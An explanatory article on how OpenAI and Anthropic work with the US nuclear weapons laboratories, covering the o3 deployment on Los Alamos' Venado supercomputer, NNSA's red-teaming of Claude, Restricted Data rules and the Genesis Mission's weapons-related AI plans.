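# AI developers' partnerships with US nuclear weapons laboratories

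## The nuclear weapons laboratories and what they exchange with AI companies

Since 2024, companies that build advanced AI models have worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy responsible for designing and maintaining US nuclear weapons. Its three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed in January 2025 to put its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has let NNSA specialists probe Claude for knowledge that could help someone build a bomb, and later built a monitoring tool with them. Both companies also publish rules about weapons, and it isn't obvious that work for a nuclear arsenal fits those rules. The answer depends partly on what the laboratories do, which is more varied than the phrase "nuclear security"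 suggests.

### NNSA and its laboratories

The Department of Defense operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry US nuclear warheads. The Department of Energy designs, produces and maintains the warheads through NNSA, which Congress created in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), NNSA's roughly 2,000 federal employees oversee eight sites that contractors run. Someone who uses an AI model at Los Alamos therefore usually works for a consortium of two universities and the research organisation Battelle, not directly for the government.

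Readers of news about military AI can easily miss the division between the departments. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used records that his outlet, The Intercept, had sued to obtain about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Because those dealings are with the Pentagon, they are poor evidence about what happens at the weapons laboratories.

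Los Alamos (founded in 1943) and Livermore (1952) designed the nuclear explosives in all US warheads. Sandia (1949) is responsible for the non-nuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire them, and for making each warhead work with its missile or aircraft. Together the three labs employ about 35,600 permanent staff. NNSA also wants Los Alamos to manufacture 30 plutonium pits a year. A pit is the core of a warhead's first stage.

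The nuclear weapons laboratories cannot check their work with explosive nuclear tests, because the United States has observed a moratorium on them since 1992, after carrying out 1,054. The laboratories rely instead on stockpile stewardship, which the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page describes as a programme of computer modelling, non-nuclear experiments and diagnostics. Scientists use these to predict how ageing affects a warhead's parts and to judge whether it remains safe and reliable.

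Industry now invests far more in AI than the government does, and this explains much of the laboratories' interest in the technology. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, told an audience in Washington that modelling thermonuclear detonations had made the agency the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years. With AI, he said, "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

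Stewardship originally meant keeping old warheads going through partial refurbishment. But the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, concluded that partial refurbishment no longer served US interests, and NNSA is now running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) said his foremost responsibility was to speed up modernisation of the stockpile and of the science and production sites that support it.

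### What "nuclear security" includes

In US government usage, "nuclear security" covers nuclear weapons themselves as well as what the phrase ordinarily suggests, such as guarding nuclear sites and intercepting smuggled uranium. Federal law uses the term "nuclear security enterprise" for the weapons laboratories and the plants that produce warheads and their components.

Congress charged NNSA from the start with both promoting nonproliferation and enhancing the performance of the nuclear stockpile, "including the ability to design, produce, and test" (*50 USC 2401*). NNSA's own mission statement puts delivering weapons first, ahead of protecting the country from nuclear threats. The Department of Energy's "Nuclear Security" page lists the design and delivery of warheads alongside tasks such as stopping terrorists from smuggling nuclear material. A practical reason to keep the two jobs together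 is that judging whether a foreign programme or a terrorist's device would work takes people who understand how to design a working weapon.

Livermore leads the design work on the W80-4, a refurbished warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile. NNSA expects to complete the first production unit in fiscal 2027, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. NNSA's nonproliferation work includes removing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can be used to make bombs, from civilian sites around the world. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) also mentions an emergency team that provides security at major events, including the 2026 football World Cup.

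NNSA requested $32.80 billion for fiscal 2027, of which $27.44 billion (about 84 percent) is for weapons activities and $2.39 billion (about 7 percent) is for nonproliferation and counterterrorism. The weapons request is 35 percent above the amount Congress enacted for 2026, and the nonproliferation request is 1 percent above. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how individual scientists use chatbots. But they are a reason not to assume that a company that "supports nuclear security" is mainly helping with nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

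OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the laboratories' nuclear security programme as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to secure nuclear materials and weapons. Someone who believes in deterrence could defend that description, on the grounds that a reliable arsenal prevents nuclear war. But a reader would not guess from it that the same laboratories design and modernise warheads.

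### Restricted Data and the limits of private testing

Most of the detailed knowledge behind these weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved into another category.

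Unusually, new information that fits the definition counts as classified until an official decides otherwise, even if nobody has marked it. The Department of Energy can also classify information that a person or company generated without a government contract, though only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing and with a public notice.

Restricted Data does not cover all information about nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* pairs secrecy with a policy of encouraging the free interchange of scientific ideas, and the regulation roughly separates general knowledge from specific knowledge. It presumes that basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in production are Restricted Data, as is the behaviour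 of materials inside a nuclear explosion where that behaviour matters mainly to weapon designers.

A language model trained on public text can be expected to reproduce much of the information on the open side of that line. Safety testers want to know whether it can also work out information on the classified side, but a company has no good way to find out alone. Grading a detailed answer about weapon design requires knowing the correct answer, which staff without security clearances cannot lawfully access. Hiring someone with access doesn't solve the problem, because the regulation forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data they find in the open literature, since confirmation is itself a leak. If the company's own physicists worked out the correct answer from scratch, they would have produced the kind of information that the Secretary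 of Energy may classify.

The criminal penalties for passing on Restricted Data are severe but narrower than they might seem. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who does so intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can face life imprisonment. An honest safety test involves no such intent, and the classification regulation does not forbid a company to ask its own model how a bomb works. Anthropic has called evaluating these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone", which seems about right, because a company needs the government's help to lawfully obtain the knowledge required to grade the model's answers.

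Restricted Data also constrains the laboratories, because a model that helps with a classified warhead problem has to run on a system authorised to hold the data. In mid-2026 NNSA authorised its first commercial cloud environment for this kind of material, set up with Amazon Web Services. *NNSA’s Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the environment will host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI-for-science programme.

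### The treaty and the terms of the debate

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. The treaty forbids these five to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. It does not forbid a private company to help one of the five with its own arsenal, so whether a company should do so depends on national law and the company's own rules.

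Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to new states or to terrorist groups. Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. NNSA's tests of Claude are motivated by concern about horizontal proliferation, while a model that sped up warhead design at Los Alamos would raise concerns about vertical proliferation. People can care a great deal about one and very little about the other, and a company rule that just refers to "nuclear weapons" doesn't make clear which one its drafters meant.

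The government's testers look for uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person, group or state could do without it. Uplift depends as much on what the user could already do as on the model. A chatbot that explains nuclear fission adds almost nothing for someone who can use a library. The same chatbot might save a weapons engineer a week by debugging a simulation, though the engineer could have built the weapon anyway. One way to look for uplift is red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful behaviour or information out of a model as an attacker would.

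Developers attach consequences to the results of such tests. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or some other action, such as delaying a release. A red line is a limit that a developer says it will not cross, or will not let its models or users cross, whatever the model's ability. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the red lines in its Defense Department contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of these limits mentions nuclear weapons.

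### Models one way, expertise the other

The laboratories want models from industry, which can build them faster than the government can. Under the January 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer shared by researchers from all three weapons laboratories, and it said that its staff with security clearances would consult on safety. NNSA (2026) announced that other work at the agency had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle.

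The companies want knowledge they cannot lawfully acquire alone. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

The same company can both supply models to the government and take its advice. OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos on whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon before it signed the 2025 agreement, and Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* noted that a division of the laboratory was already studying how to use GPT-4o safely in bioscience. Anthropic has supplied Claude to Livermore. The two kinds of exchange raise different questions. The main question about expertise given to a company is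 whether it makes the public's use of the company's models safer. Even excellent safeguards on public chatbots don't show what a laboratory does with the models it receives, so that has to be examined separately.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic and NNSA begin assessing Claude for nuclear proliferation risk. |
| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI announces its agreement to put a reasoning model on Venado at Los Alamos. |
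| July 2025 | Livermore extends access to Claude across the laboratory. |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's models go into use at Los Alamos. |
| August 2025 | Anthropic describes the nuclear-risk classifier it built with NNSA. |
| 24 November 2025 | An executive order launches the Genesis Mission, which includes nuclear weapons work. |
| December 2025 | The Department of Energy announces Genesis Mission agreements with AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. |
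| February 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. |
| 24 June 2026 | NNSA announces the Aires Tide test vehicle. |
| Around 30 June 2026 | NNSA announces its first cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, as FedScoop reports. |
| 8 July 2026 | OpenAI publishes its national security principles. |
| 8 September 2026 | Biddle publishes records of AI companies' work for the Pentagon. |
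| 14 September 2026 | Williams writes that the Genesis platform will help improve warhead designs. |

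## OpenAI's models on the Los Alamos classified supercomputer

OpenAI first worked with Los Alamos on biology. In July 2024, the company and the laboratory's Bioscience Division announced a study of whether GPT-4o, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, could help people with practical laboratory work. They planned to have experts and novices carry out a harmless procedure built from standard tasks, such as putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge (OpenAI, 2024). These tasks stood in for more complex ones that could also help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers would measure uplift by how much GPT-4o improved people's accuracy and ability to finish the tasks.

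Earlier tests had covered only written work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said its researchers had found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information that could lead to a biological threat. But someone who knows the steps of a procedure may still be unable to carry it out with real samples. GPT-4o could also take in speech and images, so a novice might point a camera at a failing experiment and ask what had gone wrong. OpenAI described the study again in two announcements in 2025, calling the collaboration successful in one, but gave no results in either.

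### The agreement of January 2025

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement under which the laboratories would use a model for their own research instead of helping to test one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended the announcement in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, then ten days old. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) treated the deal partly as an attempt to build good relations with that administration.

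OpenAI promised to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. It had trained its o-series reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and they did better than earlier chatbots at mathematics and science. Officials had cut the ribbon on Venado less than a year earlier, on 15 April 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Venado contains 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a general-purpose processor with an AI accelerator, so it can run large language models as well as conventional physics simulations.

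Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft, which it called its preferred partner for AI computing infrastructure, but did not explain what Microsoft would do. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA had already built the computer, so Microsoft did not need to supply it. The laboratory did not mention Microsoft in its announcements of the partnership and the launch. Microsoft may have helped adapt the model to the laboratory's hardware, but this is speculation.

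### Delivery and the move to a classified network

In January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a "secure, classified network". On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3, a successor to o1. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text that day but wrote "o-series reasoning models" instead of o3.

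Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* gives the only detailed public account of how the model reached Los Alamos. In it, the journalist Joshua Keating reported that OpenAI representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, and did not say who told him about the briefcases. The article discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI. None of this makes the account implausible, but neither the laboratory nor NNSA described the delivery in their announcements of the launch.

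The dates given for Venado's move to the secure network don't quite fit together. According to Vox, scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and the laboratory moved it to the secure network in August. If so, o3 was on the machine for up to three months before anyone could use it on classified problems. But "earlier this year" would be an odd way for the laboratory to describe something it had done that same month. In June, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025) still described the move as planned, but this newsletter item reused the January text and so is weak evidence. The laboratory has not given an exact date. 28 August is the date of an announcement, and people may have started using o3 well before then.

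During Venado's first year, researchers used it for unclassified work on materials, disease and the electricity grid. Vox reported that moving it to a classified network cut off a number of ongoing projects.

### What changes when the model runs at the laboratory

When someone uses ChatGPT over the internet, their questions go to computers that OpenAI or its cloud providers control, and the user never has a copy of the model. Los Alamos instead received a copy to run on its classified supercomputer.

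In 2025 NNSA had not yet authorised any commercial cloud to hold Restricted Data, so to use a commercial model with that data legally, the laboratories needed a copy on a government computer. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said what level of classified information users may give o3, or whether that includes Restricted Data, though Vox reported that the system now has access to highly sensitive data on nuclear weapons.

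OpenAI also took a risk, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run a model without its developer, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Weights are hard to steal from a closed network inside a guarded laboratory, and armed guards make sense for the journey there. But OpenAI and Los Alamos have not said whether the laboratory's copy is encrypted, whether staff there may train it further, or what happens to it when the agreement ends.

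#### Who can see the prompts

Los Alamos keeps these computers off the wider internet. Scientists type questions to o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, but the questions never reach OpenAI's servers. The laboratory can presumably log them. OpenAI employees with security clearances might be able to read the logs, though a clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular secret. Nobody has published the rules on what the laboratory records, how long it keeps the records or who may read them.

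By default, the model at Los Alamos does not retain secrets from its conversations or repeat them to the public. Its weights change only if someone deliberately retrains it, and it has no connection to the copies that serve ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether anyone has trained a version of o3 on classified data. Los Alamos did not mention retraining when it announced the launch, and a scientist can give o3 a classified document to analyse without retraining it. Vox described the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as "training data for artificial intelligence", but this could refer to other AI systems that the laboratory builds and uses. Some of the laboratory's nuclear data is so sensitive that staff keep it on physical media, away from any accessible network.

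#### How updates arrive

OpenAI can replace a model it hosts at any time. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had become available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, a hosted service authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products. Updating the model on Venado requires someone to bring new weights into the laboratory, which presumably has to approve them before connecting anything to a classified system.

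Scientists may like having a local copy because it stays the same until the laboratory changes it. A hosted model can change from week to week, which makes results hard to reproduce. But a local copy also keeps its faults. If OpenAI discovers a new way people can trick o3 and fixes the public version, the fix doesn't reach Los Alamos until someone carries it in.

#### Which safeguards still operate

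Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This training is in the weights, so it would have arrived with them unless OpenAI supplied a special version. Other safeguards are separate from the model, including classifiers that scan conversations for signs of misuse, staff who review flagged conversations, and the company's power to close an account. OpenAI normally runs these itself, but it can't do so remotely for Venado because it can't reach that computer from its own servers. It could have installed classifiers on Venado along with o3, but it has not said whether it did.

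OpenAI also hasn't said whether o3 at Los Alamos refuses the same requests as the public version. OpenAI would have an obvious reason to change this behaviour, since a model that declined to discuss the physics of nuclear weapons would frustrate many of its users there. But that isn't evidence that OpenAI has changed it.

OpenAI has argued that where a model runs affects how well a company can enforce its rules. In its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI offered its models only through the cloud, with safeguards that it manages and classifiers that it can update, and said it would not supply models without safety training. It believed its red lines were "more enforceable because deployment is limited to the cloud", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. By the same reasoning, OpenAI has less control over how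 its models are used on Venado, and has to rely more on the laboratory's own controls and on its promise that cleared employees would review the uses.

Public chatbots have safeguards largely because anyone, including a would-be terrorist, can open an account. The users of a classified computer have clearances, and many already know far more about nuclear weapons than o3 could tell them. The lack of classifiers therefore adds little to the risk that someone new acquires a nuclear weapon, except through a disloyal employee. But without classifiers, it is harder for OpenAI to find out whether the laboratories are using the model only for the purposes it agreed to.

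### What OpenAI and the laboratory said the model was for

OpenAI's January 2025 announcement listed six uses:

- basic science
- the treatment and prevention of disease
- cybersecurity and protection of the power grid
- energy
- the detection of biological, cyber and other threats
- fundamental mathematics and physics

The laboratory published the same six items on the same day, word for word but in a different order. OpenAI presented them as ways the laboratories would use its models, while the laboratory presented them as examples of what such collaborations could achieve.

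OpenAI addressed nuclear weapons separately, writing that the laboratories also run a nuclear security programme aimed at "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". It called this use "highly consequential" and said the partnership would support it.

In its own announcement, the laboratory said that the models would serve "national security research", a phrase vague enough to cover everything it does. It did not mention nuclear war, nuclear materials or nuclear weapons. OpenAI was therefore more open than the laboratory about the agreement covering nuclear work, although its description left out warhead design.

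OpenAI said the partnership would support part of the laboratories' existing programme, without specifying which part, and described that programme as focused on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing weapons. Some readers mistook this for a description of the partnership itself, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* reported it that way.

In its more concrete August 2025 announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Venado would now be used for "studying plutonium aging, ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", and other national security research. Studying plutonium aging helps scientists judge how long existing plutonium pits will last, which is ordinary stockpile stewardship. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* accordingly described the project as research for the nuclear weapons stockpile,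 and Vox later reported that the laboratory had moved Venado so that scientists could use it for weapons research.

The laboratory was describing the uses of Venado, not specifically of o3, and Venado also runs simulations that need no language model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was talking about simulation when he told Vox that scientists can give a simulated weapon a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways". A chatbot might help to write the code for such a simulation or to interpret the output, but neither Grider nor the laboratory, in its announcement, said that o3 does this. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI's model is available to people who work on the stockpile, but what they ask it is not public.

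By December 2025 OpenAI was using vaguer language. Its *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described the Venado installation as support for "complex scientific and national research challenges" and did not mention nuclear weapons. It also announced a memorandum of understanding with the department that covers the Genesis Mission, among other things. The memorandum provides for sharing information and leaves specific projects to later agreements.

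### Users and results

Descriptions of the January 2025 agreement often mention 15,000 scientists. OpenAI was describing the size of the national laboratories' scientific workforce when it wrote that they "host approximately 15,000 scientists". Engadget reported this as a promise to give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's latest models, and the Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 would have access to Venado itself.

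Only researchers from the three weapons laboratories, out of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, share Venado. Since 2025 they have also needed permission to use a classified network. The second claim therefore can't be right about who uses the machine. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has published how many people use o3 there, and the number could be a few dozen or several thousand.

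Two other figures could also be mistaken for measures of how much scientists use OpenAI's models on Venado. More than 1,000 scientists tried out AI models at an event that OpenAI and the Department of Energy's laboratories held across nine sites, but it was separate from the Venado project. The laboratory said in August 2025 that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications". It had used the same phrase in January, before OpenAI delivered o3, so the figure can't be a count of the model's uses on Venado.

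The best evidence of heavy use comes from Grider, who runs the laboratory's supercomputers and so is in a good position to know. He told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start, and said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." But he gave no numbers, and demand doesn't show that the models help, because people can come to depend on a tool even if it gives them plausible wrong answers.

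Most of the other praise came at the launch, before there was much to report. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said work that once took years "could happen in months". Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said the partnership would help the United States keep a competitive advantage in AI. Both men were making predictions and had an interest in the project's success. The laboratory claimed "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" from Venado's first year, but it credited these to the computer, and o3 arrived about a year after the ribbon-cutting.

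No measured result from o3 on Venado appears to be public. No published work compares how fast or how accurately scientists work with and without it, reports its error rate, or describes a finding that depended on it. Secrecy explains some of this, because a paper about a warhead problem would itself be classified. But the laboratory could release the number of users, or the time o3 saves on unclassified programming tasks, without revealing anything about a weapon. OpenAI and Los Alamos planned a similar measurement in 2024 for people doing biology with GPT-4o, so they know how to design one.

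The model could be useful despite this silence, because the laboratories employ many people who write code and read technical documents, and reasoning models are good at helping with both. Judging by the public evidence, o3 has probably been popular at Los Alamos, but how much it has improved the laboratory's work is unknown.

### Newer models and machines

As of early October 2026, o3 was the latest OpenAI model publicly reported to be on Venado, and it was well behind the models that OpenAI offered to other government customers. The laboratory may have installed a newer one without announcing it, as it has no obligation to describe what runs on a classified computer. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" but did not name them, so its statement does not show whether they included a model newer than o3.

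In July 2026 NNSA (2026) presented plans for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Vox reported that one is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, partly to make up for the projects that lost access when Venado moved. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the o3 launch, it said it expected to expand its collaboration with OpenAI as it acquired more AI computing power. The laboratory has not said whether OpenAI's models will run on Mission or Vision.

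## How far AI at the weapons laboratories extends to warhead work

People who work on the US stockpile can use OpenAI's o3 on Venado, but that is weak evidence of how much AI is used in warhead work. The weapons laboratories use many kinds of AI, including tools they built themselves, and officials often don't say which kind they mean. The uses they have described publicly fall into four groups: general science and office work, nonproliferation and emergency response, stockpile stewardship, and the design or production of new weapons.

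In the table, "documented" means a public source names a commercial model used for that purpose. "Possible" means people doing the work have access to a commercial model. "Unknown" means the model could be commercial or the laboratories' own.

| Group | Use of AI | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| General science and office work | Claude for staff across Livermore | Documented: Claude |
| | Genesis Mission projects on fusion, nuclear fuel and minerals | Unknown |
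| | Data analysis at NNSA | Unknown |
| Nonproliferation and emergency response | Some emergency operations | Unknown |
| | Detecting secret weapons programmes, nuclear forensics, faster emergency response (planned) | Unknown |
| Stockpile stewardship | Plutonium ageing research on Venado | Possible: OpenAI's o3 |
| | Livermore's Vidya machine-learning tools | None documented; built from open-source software |
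| | Fusion target design at Livermore | Unknown |
| | Digitising old test records, running experiments (planned) | Unknown |
| | The Aires Tide flight test vehicle | Documented by one trade magazine: an OpenAI model |
| New weapon design or production | New ways to purify plutonium (planned) | Unknown |
| | Design of weapon components and full systems (planned) | Unknown |
| | Classified cloud shared by design and production sites | Unknown |

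### The Genesis Mission and its company agreements

Many of these uses now come under the Genesis Mission, through which the Department of Energy wants to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI models into one platform. Vox called it a $320 million initiative in April 2026, but Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, put it at $5 billion in July.

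The Department of Energy announced agreements with AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in December 2025. Cummings (2026), in *DOE Unveils 26 AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission, Signs 24 Partners*, counted 24 partner organisations but dated the signing to mid-February 2026, not December. These agreements are not evidence that the companies' models are used for weapons work, because the Genesis Mission is broad enough that a partner could work on fusion for years without working on warheads.

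In February 2026 the department published 26 research goals, or "challenges", for the mission. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. The true number may be slightly higher, because the magazine did not describe another challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence".

Some of the mission's challenges go well beyond stockpile stewardship, although a Department of Energy fact sheet gives the impression that the weapons work is mostly that. The fact sheet describes the mission's national security work as keeping the stockpile safe and reliable while speeding up the development of materials for defence.

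### General science and office work

Lawrence Livermore is the clearest example of a weapons laboratory using a named commercial model outside the Venado project. In July 2025 it extended Claude for Enterprise, the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to organisations, to its whole staff. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) put that staff at nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, which is a count of employees rather than Claude users. Axios didn't report what they used it for, and President Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic put their access in doubt.

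Livermore designs warheads and has access to Claude, but there is no public evidence that Claude designed any part of a weapon. Claude for Enterprise is a hosted service, and NNSA did not give any cloud an agency-wide authorisation for Restricted Data until June 2026. Before then, Livermore staff could not lawfully have pasted a warhead design into a conversation unless the laboratory had its own authorised system with a copy of Claude on it, which nobody has reported. They could still have used Claude for unclassified jobs that help a weapons programme indirectly, such as debugging general-purpose code.

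The three laboratories also lead publicly announced science projects under the Genesis Mission. Livermore leads ten, on subjects such as fusion, biology, quantum technology and Earth systems, according to its *AI at LLNL*. Horwath reported that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13, in areas including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. These projects have plausible civilian purposes, but they aren't clearly separate from weapons work. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI, told Scientific American that much of the science the department wants to accelerate is dual use. A particle accelerator, for example, can also help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

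NNSA itself uses AI to keep data consistent across its software, find clusters in the data and generate analysis. James Wolff, the agency's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official* (2026) that AI made its work better and faster, and that he would reduce support staff as a result. The article does not name a model for any of these uses.

### Nonproliferation and emergency response

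NNSA has also delegated some of its emergency operations to AI. The Department of Energy told FedScoop that without the AI, a "large team" would have had to write the necessary software.

The Genesis Mission has more ambitious plans for the Nuclear Emergency Support Teams, which respond to nuclear and radiological threats. The teams currently rely on manual review and on AI models that adapt poorly to new data. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes a system that would combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports, and cut the time from detection to response from days to hours. It also calls for rigorous red-teaming and auditable human approval steps. A longer and apparently later list from the department describes the same system but omits both safeguards and adds semi-autonomous drones and automated risk scores for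 nuclear sites. The department may still intend to include the safeguards.

The longer list also covers detecting secret weapons programmes. Civilian nuclear power is growing, which makes it harder to tell a military programme from a peaceful one. The department wants models that can search satellite images, environmental sensor data and intelligence for small anomalies, then give analysts the evidence and a confidence score.

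Nuclear forensics is harder to place in one group. After a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, AI tools would analyse the debris and help reconstruct the device, so that officials could work out who built it. This would help against terrorism, but the department also presents it as a way to make the threat of American retaliation credible, which is part of deterrence.

An error in this kind of work could have extremely serious consequences. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warned in Scientific American that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". His concern applies particularly to assessing actual or possible attacks, when officials may have little time to check an answer. The department hasn't said whether it would use a commercial model for any of these systems.

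### Stockpile stewardship

Much of the AI used in stockpile stewardship predates ChatGPT and doesn't depend on it. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up the Vidya project, in which computer scientists and physicists adapt open-source machine-learning software to make design work more efficient and to inform decisions about the stockpile. Officials who say that AI helps maintain warheads may be referring to this kind of work.

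The same caution applies to the August 2025 announcement of o3's launch on Venado. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said the agency was already using its computing power for AI that analysed diagnostic data, improved the design of experiments and helped to run facilities. She then said the partnership with OpenAI would help all three weapons laboratories with pressing national security problems. Only the second statement was about OpenAI, and it was a prediction. No one has said that o3 contributed to the plutonium ageing research on Venado, though it may well have.

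Language models have a more definite role in a Livermore system called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant. According to *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025), the system connects them to MARBL, a physics simulation code, so that they can write input files for simulations. The simulations help researchers design targets for inertial confinement fusion, which compresses a tiny capsule of fuel until the fuel fuses. Livermore does this research both for energy and to study conditions like those inside a nuclear explosion, so the system falls under both general science and stewardship. It is not established whether the system uses any commercial model.

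Two of the Genesis challenges concern the evidence that stewardship relies on. The first would digitise records from eight decades of classified experiments, weapons tests and other nuclear research, many of which survive only as handwritten notes, printed reports or photographs. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported that AI would turn these records into datasets, cross-referenced to past test results, that scientists could search and load into simulations. The second would automate experiments at places such as a Los Alamos facility that uses giant X-ray machines to film imploding mock materials, with AI helping to schedule the experiments and adjust them while they run.

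A better archive would help scientists judge whether an old warhead still works. It would be at least as useful to someone designing a new one, who can't test it and has to compare it with designs tested earlier. The department says the archive should support "research, design, and production," so it evidently has both uses in mind.

### Designing and producing new weapons

The strategic deterrence challenge includes AI agents that would "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and pass only the best options to scientists. The department thinks this could cut the process from months to days. Other challenges on the first list would use AI to speed up safety planning at hazardous production sites and to improve the handoff between the laboratories that design weapons and the plants that build them.

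The longer list adds a challenge on design itself, in which the Department of Energy proposes to work with the Pentagon on AI that would cut the time it takes to design "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems" from years to months. The AI would turn a list of requirements into the settings for a simulation and generate the mesh, which divides an object into small pieces for calculation. It would also help design tests and pick out the results that most need an expert's attention. Physicists and engineers would monitor and steer the process.

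Most of these tasks support design work, so saying that AI will design warheads would overstate the plan. But if the supporting tasks take up most of the development time, automating them would still speed up the arrival of new weapons considerably. The department wants AI to help the United States keep "a decisive advantage in the pace of weapons innovation".

IFP, a science policy think tank in Washington, summarised one of the mission's goals as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". "Better" is fair, but "more" is less certain because the stated aim of the design challenge is faster development, with no mention of a larger arsenal. The department describes the AI as models and "agentic workflows", meaning systems that carry out a series of steps with some independence, and does not name any company's product.

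#### The cloud for Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026, NNSA and Amazon Web Services announced a cloud environment that can hold Restricted Data classified as Secret (NNSA, 2026). It supports product development, simulation and data analysis, and lets designers at the laboratories and manufacturers at the plants share classified work and use the same tools.

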